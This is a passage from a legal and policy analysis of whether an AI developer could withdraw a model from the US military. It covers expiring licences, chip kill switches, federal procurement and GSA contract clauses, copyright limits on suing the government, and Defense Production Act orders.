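Suppose a licence lasts 30 days and the developer renews it every 7. If the developer decides to stop renewing it, the customer can use the model for another 23 to 30 days, depending on how recently the licence was renewed. Even if the developer doesn't announce its decision, the customer gets 23 days' warning, because it finds out when the next renewal fails to arrive.

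A government could issue an order well within that time. Hegseth's February ultimatum gave Anthropic only three days. On that timetable, an order would arrive with about 20 days left on the licence, and the developer could obey it in a minute by signing a new licence. An expiring licence therefore lets the government make a simple demand for renewal.

A US court can make a temporary order within days in an emergency, but a final decision takes far longer. The appeals court ruled on Anthropic's designation about six months after Hegseth signed it. Under a 30-day licence, the temporary order would settle most of the dispute in practice. If the judge ordered the developer to keep renewing the licence, the military would have the model for the whole case. Otherwise the model would stop working months before the final decision.

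Replacing the model is the slowest. If it takes the 180 days that the Pentagon allowed for removing Claude, the length of the licence makes a great difference:

| Licence lasts, with renewal every 7 days | Use left when the developer stops renewing | Time without any model |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 23 to 30 days | 150 to 157 days |
| 90 days | 83 to 90 days | 90 to 97 days |
| 187 days | 180 to 187 days | None |

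With a 30-day licence, the customer would go without a model for about five months. At 20 units a month, as in the earlier example, it would lose about 100 units, compared with 18 with a frozen copy. This larger loss, L, lowers w and gives the government a stronger reason to intervene. All these periods start only after the developer has learned of a breach and decided to act.

### The shutdown mechanism as a vulnerability

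A military has good reason to refuse such a mechanism even from a supplier it trusts. Software that stops a model when permission is missing will do so whether the developer has refused to renew that permission, a courier has failed to arrive or an enemy has cut the link. Wei and Shu accept that a system that stops in every doubtful case may be safer than one that keeps running, but call it "strategically brittle" if the military has no replacement ready.

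A 30-day licence with weekly renewal can still lapse by accident in wartime, because a siege or a damaged satellite ground station can stop every renewal for a month. Such an outage is most likely when the unit needs the model most. The licence leaves four chances to renew, on days 7, 14, 21 and 28. If each attempt failed 5% of the time, independently of the others, all four would fail about six times in a million, but failures in war are not independent.

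Security hardware can also raise false alarms. O'Gara and colleagues point out that even a low rate matters in a large cluster. If each chip wrongly shuts down once in 100,000 days, a data centre with 10,000 chips loses about one every ten days. Engineers can work around one missing chip, but a fault in the licensing software could stop all of them at once.

The developer's signing keys would be a new target for an enemy. In Petrie's design, an enemy that destroyed every copy of the keys could permanently disable the chips, and one that stole them could issue unlimited licences. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places and using different keys for different batches of chips. Even with these sensible precautions, the military would have to rely on a private company's security for as long as it used the model.

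A longer licence is the easiest concession. With 187 days, the military could replace the model before it stopped working, and a court might reach a final decision in that time. A broken link would matter only if it lasted for months. But the developer could no longer stop a forbidden use quickly, and a short war could end before the licence did. The threat to revoke the model would then be little stronger than a threat not to renew the contract.

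Another answer is dual control, where two parties hold signing keys. Suppose each party is unavailable 1% of the time, for unrelated reasons. If either can renew the licence alone, renewal is impossible only 0.01% of the time. If both must sign, it is impossible about 2% of the time, so an accidental lapse is more likely than with one key. Letting either party renew is therefore much safer for the military, but the developer cannot withdraw at all if the military holds one of the keys. An arbitrator or allied government could hold that key instead. The developer would then need that party's agreement to withdraw, and the military would have to trust an outsider.

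The developer could also design the licence so that ending it stops only updates, and the installed copy keeps running indefinitely. An enemy could then use the licence only to delay a new version. A military would probably accept this arrangement most readily, but the developer could apply pressure only by withholding new versions, which would work slowly.

As a compromise, the developer could let some functions keep working after revocation. Petrie and colleagues suggest a "baseline ruleset", a minimum of permitted work that a chip could always do after its licence expired. They compare it to a bill of rights for the chip's owner. A military model might keep translating documents, for example, but stop planning strikes. But a translated message may be part of planning a strike, and they concede that the hardware cannot verify who benefits from a computation. They also warn that nobody could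 reliably correct a mistake in the baseline later, because the owner could refuse the correction.

The same hardware could be used to prevent withdrawal. In one version of controlled deployment, Petrie and colleagues imagine a developer giving a foreign state private, irrevocable access to a model while preventing that state from copying the weights or removing the safeguards. A military that feared losing its model might ask for this arrangement instead of an expiring licence. The developer could then no longer threaten to withdraw the model and would rely on safeguards it had chosen before delivery.

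### The dispute over disabling AI chips

American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from taking advanced AI chips to China. The bill would require a way to verify where exported chips are. According to PC Perspective's *NVIDIA Says No To Backdoors In Their Hardware* (2025), it also called for assessing mechanisms to stop unauthorised use, which people soon called a kill switch.

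Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, answered that August in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It said that its chips had no kill switches and should not have them. It argued that a built-in switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and a single point of failure in hardware that also runs hospital scanners and air-traffic radar. Nvidia cited the Clipper chip of 1993, an encryption device that the National Security Agency designed with a backdoor for the government. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and users did not trust it. Nvidia accepted optional software that the customer controls, such as the remote wipe on a phone, but compared a chip with a built-in switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

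Nvidia also had sales to protect. *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* (Tom's Hardware) reported that the company published its statement in English and Chinese a week after Chinese regulators summoned its executives over suspected tracking in its H20 chips. Even so, the security argument has merit. O'Gara and colleagues, who favour research into chip controls, also cite the Clipper chip as a warning and say that any agency with the power to disable chips would attract attackers.

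Supporters of the bill replied that Nvidia was attacking something it did not contain. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* argues that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches, but the clause it cites only bars reading the law as a requirement to install them. The supporters are right, though, that finding a chip is different from turning it off. Ansari rates software location checks as achievable in the near term and remote disabling as needing further research.

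The argument has since moved towards location checks. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Senators were then considering the bill and two others on chip security for the annual defence bill. By December 1 Nvidia had said it would require certain overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips were, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Its chief executive, Jensen Huang,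 was due to face questions in Congress shortly afterwards.

Nvidia's complaint about hidden and permanent controls has little force against a licence on a model, because the developer can disclose the expiry date, the customer can agree to it, and the chips will still run other models after the licence expires. Nvidia's warning about a single point of failure applies in full.

A chip lock would also give the power to someone other than the developer. Petrie suggests national regulators, or countries that have signed an agreement, as possible authorisers. Ansari expects importing countries to resist because remote disabling would give leverage to the few states that produce advanced chips, above all the United States. If the US government controlled the lock, an American developer could not use it to withdraw a model from the American military.

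## What the contract and the licence allow

A developer may be able to stop a model without having the right to do so. Any right to withdraw has to come from its contract, and suppliers to the American government have far fewer ways out of a contract than suppliers to private companies.

### Ordinary commercial terms

Most businesses accept a developer's standard terms. Under the terms Anthropic published in 2025, either side could end the agreement without giving a reason, although Anthropic had to give 30 days' notice. Either side could also end it if the other committed a serious breach and did not fix it within 30 days. Anthropic could suspend a customer's access if it reasonably believed that the customer was breaking its usage rules. Large customers often negotiate a fixed-term contract instead, which the developer can let lapse.

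These terms favour the developer. It can withdraw without proving that the customer did anything wrong, and a customer that objects to a suspension has to go to court and do without the model in the meantime.

### Federal procurement contracts

The US government buys most things through procurement contracts, and the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) supplies their standard clauses. The Pentagon adds its own rules in a supplement, the DFARS. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many agencies, has another, the GSAR.

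Under FAR 52.212-4(l), the government may terminate a contract for commercial products or services "for its sole convenience", meaning whenever it likes. It then pays for the work done and for reasonable costs that the termination causes. The contractor has no matching right and can leave early only if the government agrees or commits a breach serious enough to release it.

Even a contractor with a good complaint usually has to keep working. The lawyer Trope, in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, traces this duty to 41 U.S.C. § 7103(g), which lets agencies demand continued performance until a dispute is over. Agencies make that demand through the standard disputes clause, FAR 52.233-1(i), which the DFARS makes mandatory. The clause requires the contractor to "proceed diligently" and obey the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract for the government. If the Pentagon used a model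 for forbidden surveillance, the developer would take its claim to that officer, and then to an appeals board or the Court of Federal Claims. The developer would have to keep supplying the model throughout this process, which can take years.

But the clause has a gap. Its basic wording covers disputes "arising under" the contract, which the FAR defines as claims that another contract clause can resolve. A claim that the government has broken the contract outright may only "relate to" the contract, and courts have released contractors from performing after a serious breach by the government. Alternate I, a variant of the clause, closes the gap by covering both kinds of claim. DFARS 233.215 has long prescribed it for aircraft, warships, missiles and their electronics, and for any contract whose continued performance the contracting officer considers vital to national security. I expect the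 officer would choose it for a model in use in a war.

Without Alternate I, a developer could stop work and argue that the government's breach had released it. But if a judge later disagreed, the developer would be in default and could owe the government the extra cost of buying a replacement.

GSA's clause on software licences, GSAR 552.212-4(w), forbids a supplier to revoke, terminate or suspend the government's rights on its own initiative, except as the contract allows. A supplier that believes an agency has broken its licence terms must keep performing the contract while it pursues a claim. The right to suspend in a developer's standard terms is therefore of little use when an agency buys through GSA.

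Declining to renew is safer for the developer, but the government often holds options to extend. Under FAR 52.217-9 it can add periods by giving notice, and under FAR 52.217-8 it can require up to six more months of services. A one-year contract with four option years and the six-month clause could bind the developer for five and a half years.

Google left the Pentagon's Project Maven by finishing its contract and not seeking a follow-on. The contract was for software that labelled the cars, buildings and people in drone footage. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel it, but management refused, and Trope thinks Google probably had no right to cancel anyway. Stopping early would also have damaged Google's performance record, which contracting officers update at least once a year and consult when they choose suppliers. Over the next three years Google won other defence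 and intelligence business, including part of a large CIA cloud contract. Leaving this way did Google little harm, but it did not stop the use that the employees objected to. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic also suggests that developers can no longer count on it to tolerate such an exit.

### Other transaction agreements

Anthropic's 2025 Pentagon award was a two-year prototype "other transaction" agreement. Like the Pentagon's other AI awards that year, it was not a procurement contract. Congress allows these agreements under 10 U.S.C. § 4022, partly to attract companies that avoid government work because of its rules. Most of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) and the statute behind the disputes clause do not apply to them. The government has a right to terminate for convenience, or to require continued performance, only if the developer agrees to it.

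The developer can ask for its own right to terminate the contract. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has published a template agreement that lets either party terminate, after consultation, if it reasonably concludes that the results will not justify the cost. An AI developer might ask for a right to terminate if the military breaks a usage restriction, with 90 days to move the work to another supplier. Whether it gets this depends on how badly the Pentagon wants the model.

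| What the developer wants to do | Ordinary commercial terms | Procurement contract | Other transaction agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave without giving a reason | Often, with notice | No | Only if negotiated |
| Suspend over a suspected breach | Usually | No, it must keep performing | Only if negotiated |
| Terminate over a proven breach | Yes, if the customer does not put it right | Risky, and Alternate I forbids it during a dispute | Depends on the agreement |
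| Decline to renew | Yes | Yes, once the government's options run out | Yes, unless it has granted options |

An exit right negotiated in a prototype agreement may not last. If the Pentagon held a competition for the original award and the prototype succeeds, § 4022(f) lets it give the same company a production contract without a new competition. That contract may be an ordinary procurement contract with all the standard clauses. The developer could then lose its exit right just as the military moves from trying out the model to relying on it.

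### Selling through another company

A developer that supplies its model through a cloud provider or a prime contractor has a contract with that company, not with the government. It can negotiate any exit right that the company will accept. If the developer then leaves, the prime contractor must still perform its own contract with the government, so it has to find another model and may claim damages from the developer.

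A careful prime contractor will try to avoid this by using flow-down clauses, which pass its own obligations on to the developer. If it has to keep working during a dispute, it will want the developer to promise the same. The developer also has a harder time enforcing its restrictions, because the Contract Disputes Act generally lets only the prime contractor bring a claim against the government. The developer would have to persuade a company that depends on Pentagon business to accuse the Pentagon of a breach.

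GSA has tried to reach these developers through its own AI clause. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) warned that a June draft would make prime contractors responsible for the compliance of companies that had no contract with the government and might not know they were serving it. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the final version passes the clause down only to subcontractors that handle government data. A developer that hands over a static model and never sees what users type into it might therefore fall outside the clause.

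### The "any lawful use" clause

An "any lawful use" clause makes it much less likely that a developer can terminate the contract for breach, because the customer may do anything the law permits, even if the developer's usage policy forbids it. A developer that objects to a lawful use can then only wait for the contract to end.

One version of the clause, in the agreement that OpenAI announced in February 2026, lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with operational requirements and established safety protocols. The system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The restriction therefore applies only where another rule already requires human control, and the department writes some of those rules itself.

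OpenAI has answered this kind of worry by saying that its contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so later changes would not loosen the limits. The published wording only partly supports this. A sentence about testing and verification cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by its date, January 25, 2023. But the restriction on autonomous weapons refers to department policy without a date, so a government lawyer could argue that it means the policy in force on the day of use.

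OpenAI says it could terminate over a breach, "as with any contract". That fairly describes commercial contracts, but if the deal is a procurement contract with the standard disputes clause, OpenAI would have to keep supplying its model while it argued about the breach. If the deal is an other transaction agreement, OpenAI's right to leave depends on the terms it negotiated, and the passages it has published do not include a termination clause.

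### GSA's proposal for an irrevocable licence

On March 6, 2026, a week after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, GSA published a draft clause for civilian and other purchases made through it. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have required a contractor to grant an "irrevocable, royalty-free, non-exclusive license" to use its AI for the length of the contract and "for any lawful Government purpose". It would have barred the system from refusing requests on the basis of the developer's own policies. The clause would have overridden any conflicting commercial terms, although the two sides could have agreed to change the licence for a particular order.

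Under an exception to the ban on refusals, contractors would not have had to retrain a model or alter its weights, so refusals trained into the model could have stayed. But contractors apparently could not have kept a separate program that blocked requests under the developer's usage policy, such as a classifier in OpenAI's safety stack.

The industry objected strongly to the draft, and not only to the licence. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), which represents contractors, wanted GSA to exempt AI that merely supports a contractor's work. GSA extended the comment deadline to April 3 and published a much narrower draft on June 17. Pullin and colleagues explain that the new draft dropped both the licence for any lawful purpose and the ban on refusals.

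The new licence was still irrevocable, but it lasted only for "the duration of the work defined in the contract", as quoted in Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). It was limited to the purposes and scope of that work and to commercially available features. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the developer kept ownership of the model and did not have to disclose its weights.

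This change helps a developer that wants to restrict how its model is used. An agency that buys a model to summarise personnel files has no licence to use it for choosing targets. But agencies largely write the scope of their own contracts, and one that wants fewer limits can describe the work broadly. Venable advised developers concerned about how their models are used to watch the breadth of each contract and order.

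GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer. PSC (2026), an association of contractors, welcomed the narrower licence but asked for more changes, including clearer limits on who owns data and intellectual property. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule altogether, and that several commenters were relieved that GSA had cut most of its language on "unbiased AI principles".

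GSA issued the final clause at the end of September as a class deviation, a change to its rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on October 19, and contracting officers may add it to existing ones. It stays in force until GSA rescinds it or turns it into a formal regulation. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) notes that the clause still overrides a contractor's conflicting policies and terms of service. Wiley's list of the main changes since June includes none to the licence, so the licence is probably still irrevocable within the scope of the work.

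The government may suspend its use of a model at any time. In June, GSA had proposed allowing suspension only until the contractor fixed a performance problem.

A developer under this clause can still decline the next contract, since the licence lasts only as long as the work. Until the work ends, the developer has no right to revoke the licence, and cutting off a hosted model would be a breach. The clause applies to the Pentagon only when it buys through GSA, so it does not change the department's own agreements with Anthropic or OpenAI.

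### Running a model after the licence ends

Suppose a developer's contract lets it revoke the licence, and it does so after learning of a forbidden use, but the military keeps running its copy on an air-gapped network. If the customer were a private company, the developer could sue for copyright or patent infringement and ask a judge to order the customer to stop.

The developer generally cannot get an injunction against the United States for infringement. Under 28 U.S.C. § 1498, the owner of a patent or copyright may sue the government only for "reasonable and entire compensation", in the Court of Federal Claims. The section also protects contractors that use the work for the government with its authorisation or consent, so the developer cannot avoid this limit by suing the cloud provider for infringement. Congress extended the patent rule to contractors in 1918, after the Navy warned that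 lawsuits against its suppliers could delay war production. It added copyright in 1960.

The developer may not have a copyright to enforce. American law protects only works with a human author, and training sets a model's weights automatically, so a court might decide that nobody owns a copyright in them. The code around the weights is easier to protect, but the customer could replace it. The developer might also sue for breach of contract or misuse of trade secrets, but there too it should expect to win money at most.

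The Pentagon might not have to pay much for unlicensed use. If the licence was part of an agreement worth $200 million over two years, the price was at most about $8.3 million a month. Six months of unlicensed use would cost the Pentagon about $50 million, or less if a judge subtracted the value of work that engineers had stopped doing. The Pentagon would have paid roughly the same without the dispute, and years sooner.

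The Navy installed a German company's 3D software on more than 400,000 computers, and the company, Bitmanagement, sued in 2016. In *Bitmanagement v. United States* (2021), a federal appeals court held that the Navy had infringed the company's copyright, because it was allowed to copy the program only if it tracked the number of users, and it had not done so properly. Bitmanagement asked for about $86 million. The Court of Federal Claims awarded $154,400, based on how many people had probably used the software rather than how many computers had it, and the appeals court upheld that figure in 2025.

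Another case shows what might happen to an expiry date built into software. An Air Force sergeant wrote a program for managing personnel data and set a date after which each version would stop working. He later transferred his rights to a company, Blueport, which tried to sell the Air Force a licence. The Air Force refused and had a contractor alter the program to run past its expiry date. Blueport sued over the copying and the removal of the lock, and in 2008 it lost both claims on appeal. The copyright claim failed partly because the author had been a government employee, which would not apply to an AI developer. The court rejected the other claim because Congress had never allowed suits against the government under the law against breaking digital locks, a ruling that would also block such a claim by an AI developer.

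Revocation therefore does very little to a government that has a working copy and is determined to use it. The loss L is close to the legal bill, because the customer can still use the model fully. Revocation does make the developer's objection official, and a contractor might pause for the day or two it takes the government to confirm in writing that it authorises the use.

Under section 1498, the government can use a copy of a model it already has, but the section does not oblige the developer to supply a copy, a new version, an engineer or access to a hosted model. An irrevocable licence therefore matters most for models that the developer hosts, because the developer could otherwise lawfully cut off the customer.

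### Usage restrictions as licence terms or as a veto

The argument behind Hegseth's refusal to give any vendor a veto is that Congress, the courts and elected officials decide what the military may do, and an unelected company should not add its own prohibitions. The Pentagon also has long experience of needing suppliers' permission. Trope cites a 2006 report by Congress's auditors, who found that the Army and Air Force could not maintain some equipment, including the C-17 and F-22 aircraft, as they wished because they had not acquired the necessary technical data rights. The department has since tried to obtain the rights to modify what it buys with or without the original supplier, and in August 2025 it published a guide on doing this for AI.

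Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, goes further and recommends that governments use openly released weights, since no vendor can withdraw them by changing its policy. This would solve the problem of the veto if the open models were good enough for the work.

The opposing view is that a usage restriction is part of what the customer agreed to buy. A licence is permission to do some things and not others, and the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's restrictions before it asked to remove them. The blogger Zvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, calls "all lawful use" highly unusual contract language. GSA's retreat in June partly supports him, because the government's own buying agency accepted a licence limited to defined work. Trope similarly concludes from Google's departure from Maven that a developer can be useful to the military without taking on every task.

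I find the second view more convincing for the classified copies of Claude. A veto is the power to stop a particular operation, and Anthropic could not see the operations or switch off the model. If its restrictions had been in a procurement contract with the standard clauses, Anthropic would have had to keep supplying the model while it complained. OpenAI's control over its classifiers is closer to a veto, yet the Pentagon accepted that arrangement on the day it broke with Anthropic.

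The Pentagon's concern is still reasonable. Commanders who depend on a single model may avoid a lawful operation near the edge of a vaguely worded restriction because they fear losing the model or spending months in a dispute with its developer. The restriction then influences a military decision even if the developer never objects. A developer that wants its restrictions to deter forbidden uses relies on this same caution, so it cannot claim that they have no effect on the military's choices.

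## Government orders to keep supplying

Even if a developer's contract lets it withdraw its model, the government may order it to keep supplying. In the United States, the order would most likely come under the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War. Title I of the Act lets the President put military orders ahead of a company's other work, and it may allow much more. The scope of these powers largely determines s, the chance that a withdrawal survives the government's attempt to override it.

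### What Title I allows

The main powers take up a single sentence of the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* (50 U.S.C. § 4511). To promote the national defence, the President may:

1. require companies to perform defence contracts before their other contracts (priority);
2. require any company he finds capable of the work to accept such a contract (compelled acceptance);
3. decide who gets materials, services and facilities, how much they get and "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary or appropriate (allocation).

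The law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, compares priority for government orders to jumping a queue and notes that the government regularly uses it to buy defence goods, including software. For an AI model, priority would give the Pentagon the same product as everyone else, but sooner.

The President can require a company to accept an order, so the company cannot escape the order's priority by refusing it. The President may use this power "for the purpose of assuring such priority", which favours a narrow reading under which the government can make a company sell what it already sells but cannot make it produce something new.

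Allocation is the broadest power and the least tested. The government used it in the Korean War to ration metals such as aluminium and copper, and during the COVID-19 pandemic to redirect medical supplies. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military's highest court, found that presidents have otherwise barely used it. He described its wording as the sort that "executive branch lawyers sneak into legislation when no one is watching". Congress extended the power to services only in 1991. Without that change, it would be hard to apply to a model running on the developer's own servers.

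The President can order Anthropic to do a job, but the priority power does not cover employment contracts, so he cannot order the company's engineers to stay and do it.

Under Title I of the Act, the President needs a finding of scarcity only to "control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market" (§ 4511(b)). The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) instead treats the finding as a condition for using Title I at all. Congress set the narrower requirement in 1953, when it ended most control of civilian markets but kept the powers for defence production. President Trump made such a finding for ventilators and protective equipment in March 2020, in an order that let the health secretary control their distribution to civilians.

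The government would therefore not need a finding of scarcity to order Anthropic to supply Claude for the Pentagon's own use. It might need one to order Anthropic to stop serving the public so that the military could have all of the company's computing capacity.

### Rated orders and the grounds for refusing them

The government normally uses the priority power by attaching a rating to a contract, which makes it a rated order. The President has delegated this power over industrial products to the Commerce Department, which lets other departments, including the Pentagon, place rated orders under its rules (15 CFR part 700). Orders rated DO go ahead of unrated orders, and orders rated DX go ahead of both DO-rated and unrated orders. A rated order must include a specific delivery date, so "as soon as possible" is not enough.

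A company that receives a rated order must also place rated orders with its own suppliers for whatever it needs to fill the order. If the Pentagon placed a rated order with Palantir for a system that runs on Claude, Palantir would have to pass the rating on to its supplier of Claude. A developer that sells only through a prime contractor is therefore still subject to the Act. The developer could also use the rating to get chips or cloud capacity ahead of its competitors.

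A company generally has to accept a rated order. Unless Commerce directs otherwise, it may refuse in five cases, as long as it does not discriminate among customers:

1. The buyer will not meet the company's regular terms of sale or payment.
2. The company does not supply the item or perform the service.
3. The company makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years.
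4. The buyer makes the item itself. This ground does not apply to orders from the US government.
5. Filling the order would violate another Commerce order or rule under the Act or related laws.

A company must also refuse a delivery date that it cannot meet, but then has to offer the earliest date that it can.

A moral objection to the customer's plans is not among the listed grounds for refusing an order. A developer would have to argue that the order conflicts with its regular terms or is for a product it does not sell, and Commerce could still direct it to accept. These grounds offer weak protection because the Commerce Secretary answers to the same President as the Secretary of War. But Commerce cannot create a power that the statute does not contain, so a developer would do better to argue that the statute does not authorize the order.

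### Penalties and immunity

Under the U.S. Code, anyone who wilfully disobeys an order under Title I faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a company whose Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million, but the possibility of prison would worry its executives.

The government can also ask a court to enforce the order. Under § 4556 of the U.S. Code, the court "shall" grant an injunction or another order once the President shows that someone has violated the Act or is about to. The Supreme Court held in *Hecht Co. v. Bowles* (1944) that nearly identical words in a wartime price-control law left judges some discretion, so an injunction is likely but not automatic. Anyone who disobeys an injunction is in contempt of court, and a judge can impose fines that grow every day.

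Section 4557 protects a company from damages and penalties for anything that results from complying with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. If Anthropic had to break a contract with a bank to serve the Pentagon first, the bank could not recover its losses from Anthropic.

This immunity weakens the kind of commitment that Schelling recommended. Suppose a developer promises to pay a charity $1 billion if it ever supplies its model to the military without its usage restrictions. The government could order it to supply the model without those restrictions, and the developer could then argue that it owes the charity nothing.

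Section 4557 also forbids a company to charge higher prices or impose different terms for a priority order than for "generally comparable" orders. This gives a developer a good reason to apply the same restrictions to every customer. If it has waived its ban on autonomous weapons for one armed force, it will struggle to explain why the Pentagon cannot have the same waiver.

### An order to keep serving the same model

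The government's power to compel a developer depends largely on whether it wants an existing product. It can most easily demand the model the Pentagon already uses, on the terms the Pentagon has already accepted. Rozenshtein considers the power to demand priority access to an existing product well established.

The developer could argue that it no longer supplies the military, but it would still be supplying the model to others, and it is not allowed to discriminate among customers. To make this argument safely, it would have to withdraw the model from everyone. The argument is slightly stronger for a special line such as Claude Gov, which only government agencies use. Even then, few judges would accept it from a company that was providing the service a week earlier.

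An order to renew an expiring licence would probably also count as an order to keep supplying, since the developer would only be repeating what it already does every week. If the model runs on an air-gapped network and its licence doesn't expire, the Pentagon would need an order only for engineers' support, because the model would keep running without one.

This gives a threat to shut down a hosted model little credibility. If the developer is certainly able to stop the model (a = 1) and very likely willing (w = 0.9), but its withdrawal has only a one in ten chance of surviving an order (s = 0.1), then P is 0.09. The developer's best chance would be that the government does not issue an order.

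### An order to drop the usage restrictions

Anthropic faced the harder case. Rozenshtein thought the Pentagon most likely wanted the same Claude without the two restrictions in the contract.

The government could argue that Claude without its restrictions is the same product, because the model's weights and abilities stay the same and only the contract terms change. The Commerce Department could direct Anthropic to accept the order despite its regular terms, or the President could use the allocation power, which lets him set conditions. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions are part of the service it sells, and that it offers nobody Claude without them.

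Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who has written about how the Act applies to AI, thought neither side's argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein agreed, but thought the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government.

The California judge's later finding that the usage policy was a purely contractual limit would further help the government, because it is hard to argue that a restriction is part of the product when the product runs the same way without it. OpenAI would have a better argument about its cloud models, because its classifiers are working software and an order to remove them would change what the customer receives.

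Allocation is still an awkward basis for such an order, because the word ordinarily means dividing up a limited supply, as the government did with copper. Anthropic was not rationing Claude or giving the Pentagon's share to another customer. To uphold the order, a court would have to accept that the power to attach conditions to an allocation includes the power to delete a seller's conditions when nothing is in short supply.

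Judges may also apply the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress before the executive can claim a vast power. The Supreme Court recently used it to strike down the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs. The government has a stronger argument here than it did on tariffs, because Congress plainly wrote the Defense Production Act to let presidents direct industry. But as Rozenshtein points out, that argument weakens the further a demand goes beyond priority access to an existing product.

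### An order to supply the next version

A developer that cannot access the customer's copy of its model relies mainly on withholding new versions, so a government order to supply them matters a great deal. The law treats a model differently before and after its public release.

Once the developer sells a new model to the public, the Pentagon can argue that it is ordering an existing product. The developer would then have at most 15 working days, about three weeks, to accept or reject the order, so the Pentagon might still come close to its target of deploying new models within 30 days of public release. A developer that releases its best model to the public therefore has little chance of keeping it from the military for long.

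A model that the developer uses only internally is better protected. The developer could cite the exception for items it makes for its own use, provided that it has filled no orders for the model. Relying on this exception would be costly, because the developer would have to give up commercial sales of the model.

A new version of Claude Gov would fall between the two. Anthropic trains Claude Gov separately, so an order for a new version would be an order to develop something. Baker doubts that the Act goes this far. According to Rozenshtein, agencies including the Department of Homeland Security believe they can make a company accept contracts for products it does not ordinarily make. Baker replied that if Congress had intended this, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". The Commerce rule partly supports him, because by default it lets a company refuse orders for items it does not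 supply.

The government would also find such an order hard to enforce. The developer must offer the earliest delivery date it can meet, but its own engineers know best how long training takes, so the government would find that date hard to dispute. The engineers could also deliver a model that passed the Pentagon's tests but was worse than it might have been. A court would have much more trouble telling whether a reluctant developer had done its best than whether a steel mill had shipped its steel.

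### An order to retrain the model

The most extreme demand would be for Anthropic to train a new Claude without the safeguards built into its weights. Retraining looks much more like making a new product than changing contract terms does. The government would have one useful textual argument, which is that the Act's definition of services includes the development of critical technology. But it is doubtful that a court would extend that definition to retraining a model against its maker's wishes.

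The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The government relied on the All Writs Act, an old law that lets courts issue orders they need to do their work. A federal magistrate judge in New York refused to issue such an order, finding that the government was asking for authority "that Congress chose not to confer". The FBI dropped its better-known case in California after finding another way into the phone, so no appeals court settled the question.

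The Pentagon would start from a stronger position than the FBI did. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, which only fills gaps in other laws, while the Defense Production Act expressly lets the government compel companies. Rozenshtein still thinks judges might hesitate to make a company build something fundamentally at odds with its own product.

Anthropic could also claim that forced retraining violates its freedom of speech. If a developer makes editorial choices when it trains a model, an order to remove the safeguards might force it to express values it rejects. The Supreme Court recognised in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that some choices about how algorithms select content are protected expression, but several justices questioned how far that principle extends. The government could answer that a contractor building to a customer's specification is not expressing its own opinions, and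 that a model on a classified network has hardly any audience. Neither answer is decisive, and no court has ruled on the question.

The Act contains one limit that resembles a conscience clause. Under § 4514(b), nobody can use Title I to make a private party help with chemical or biological warfare unless the President or a cabinet-level designee authorises it. The government might argue that Congress knew how to restrict compelled weapons work and chose not to mention autonomous weapons or surveillance. Even for chemical and biological weapons, Congress only required approval from a more senior official.

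A developer has a better chance of defeating this demand than any of the other three. But the Pentagon could usually get much of what it wanted with an easier order, because Anthropic had already trained Claude Gov to refuse less than the commercial model.

### An order day by day

Suppose a developer announces that it will stop serving a hosted model when its contract ends, and the Pentagon responds with an order. The times are rough estimates, except in the last row, which follows the timetable of the lawsuit over Anthropic's designation.

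| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Day 0 | The Pentagon places a DX order for continued service. |
| Day 1 | The developer accepts under protest, sues, and asks for a temporary restraining order to suspend the Pentagon's order. |
| Days 3 to 7 | A judge grants or refuses the restraining order. |
| Weeks 3 to 6 | After fuller argument, the judge decides whether to suspend the Pentagon's order for the rest of the case. |
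| About month 6 | An appeals court rules. |

Bullock thought that a company would most likely comply under protest because of the criminal penalties. But a DX order allows ten working days for a reply, so the developer could ask for a restraining order before answering the Pentagon. The government can shorten the deadline to 12 hours when preparing for an imminent hazard, or to six hours if the hazard has already occurred. These shorter deadlines are for emergency preparedness, and the developer could dispute whether a war abroad qualifies.

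To get a restraining order, the developer would have to show that it was likely to win and that waiting would cause harm money could not repair. A government order to run the same model for a few more months would cause the developer little harm of that kind, but an order to help with surveillance it considers wrong would cause more. The judge would weigh this harm against the harm to the military. The appeals court's reluctance in April to interfere during a conflict suggests that the judge would give the military's needs a lot of weight.

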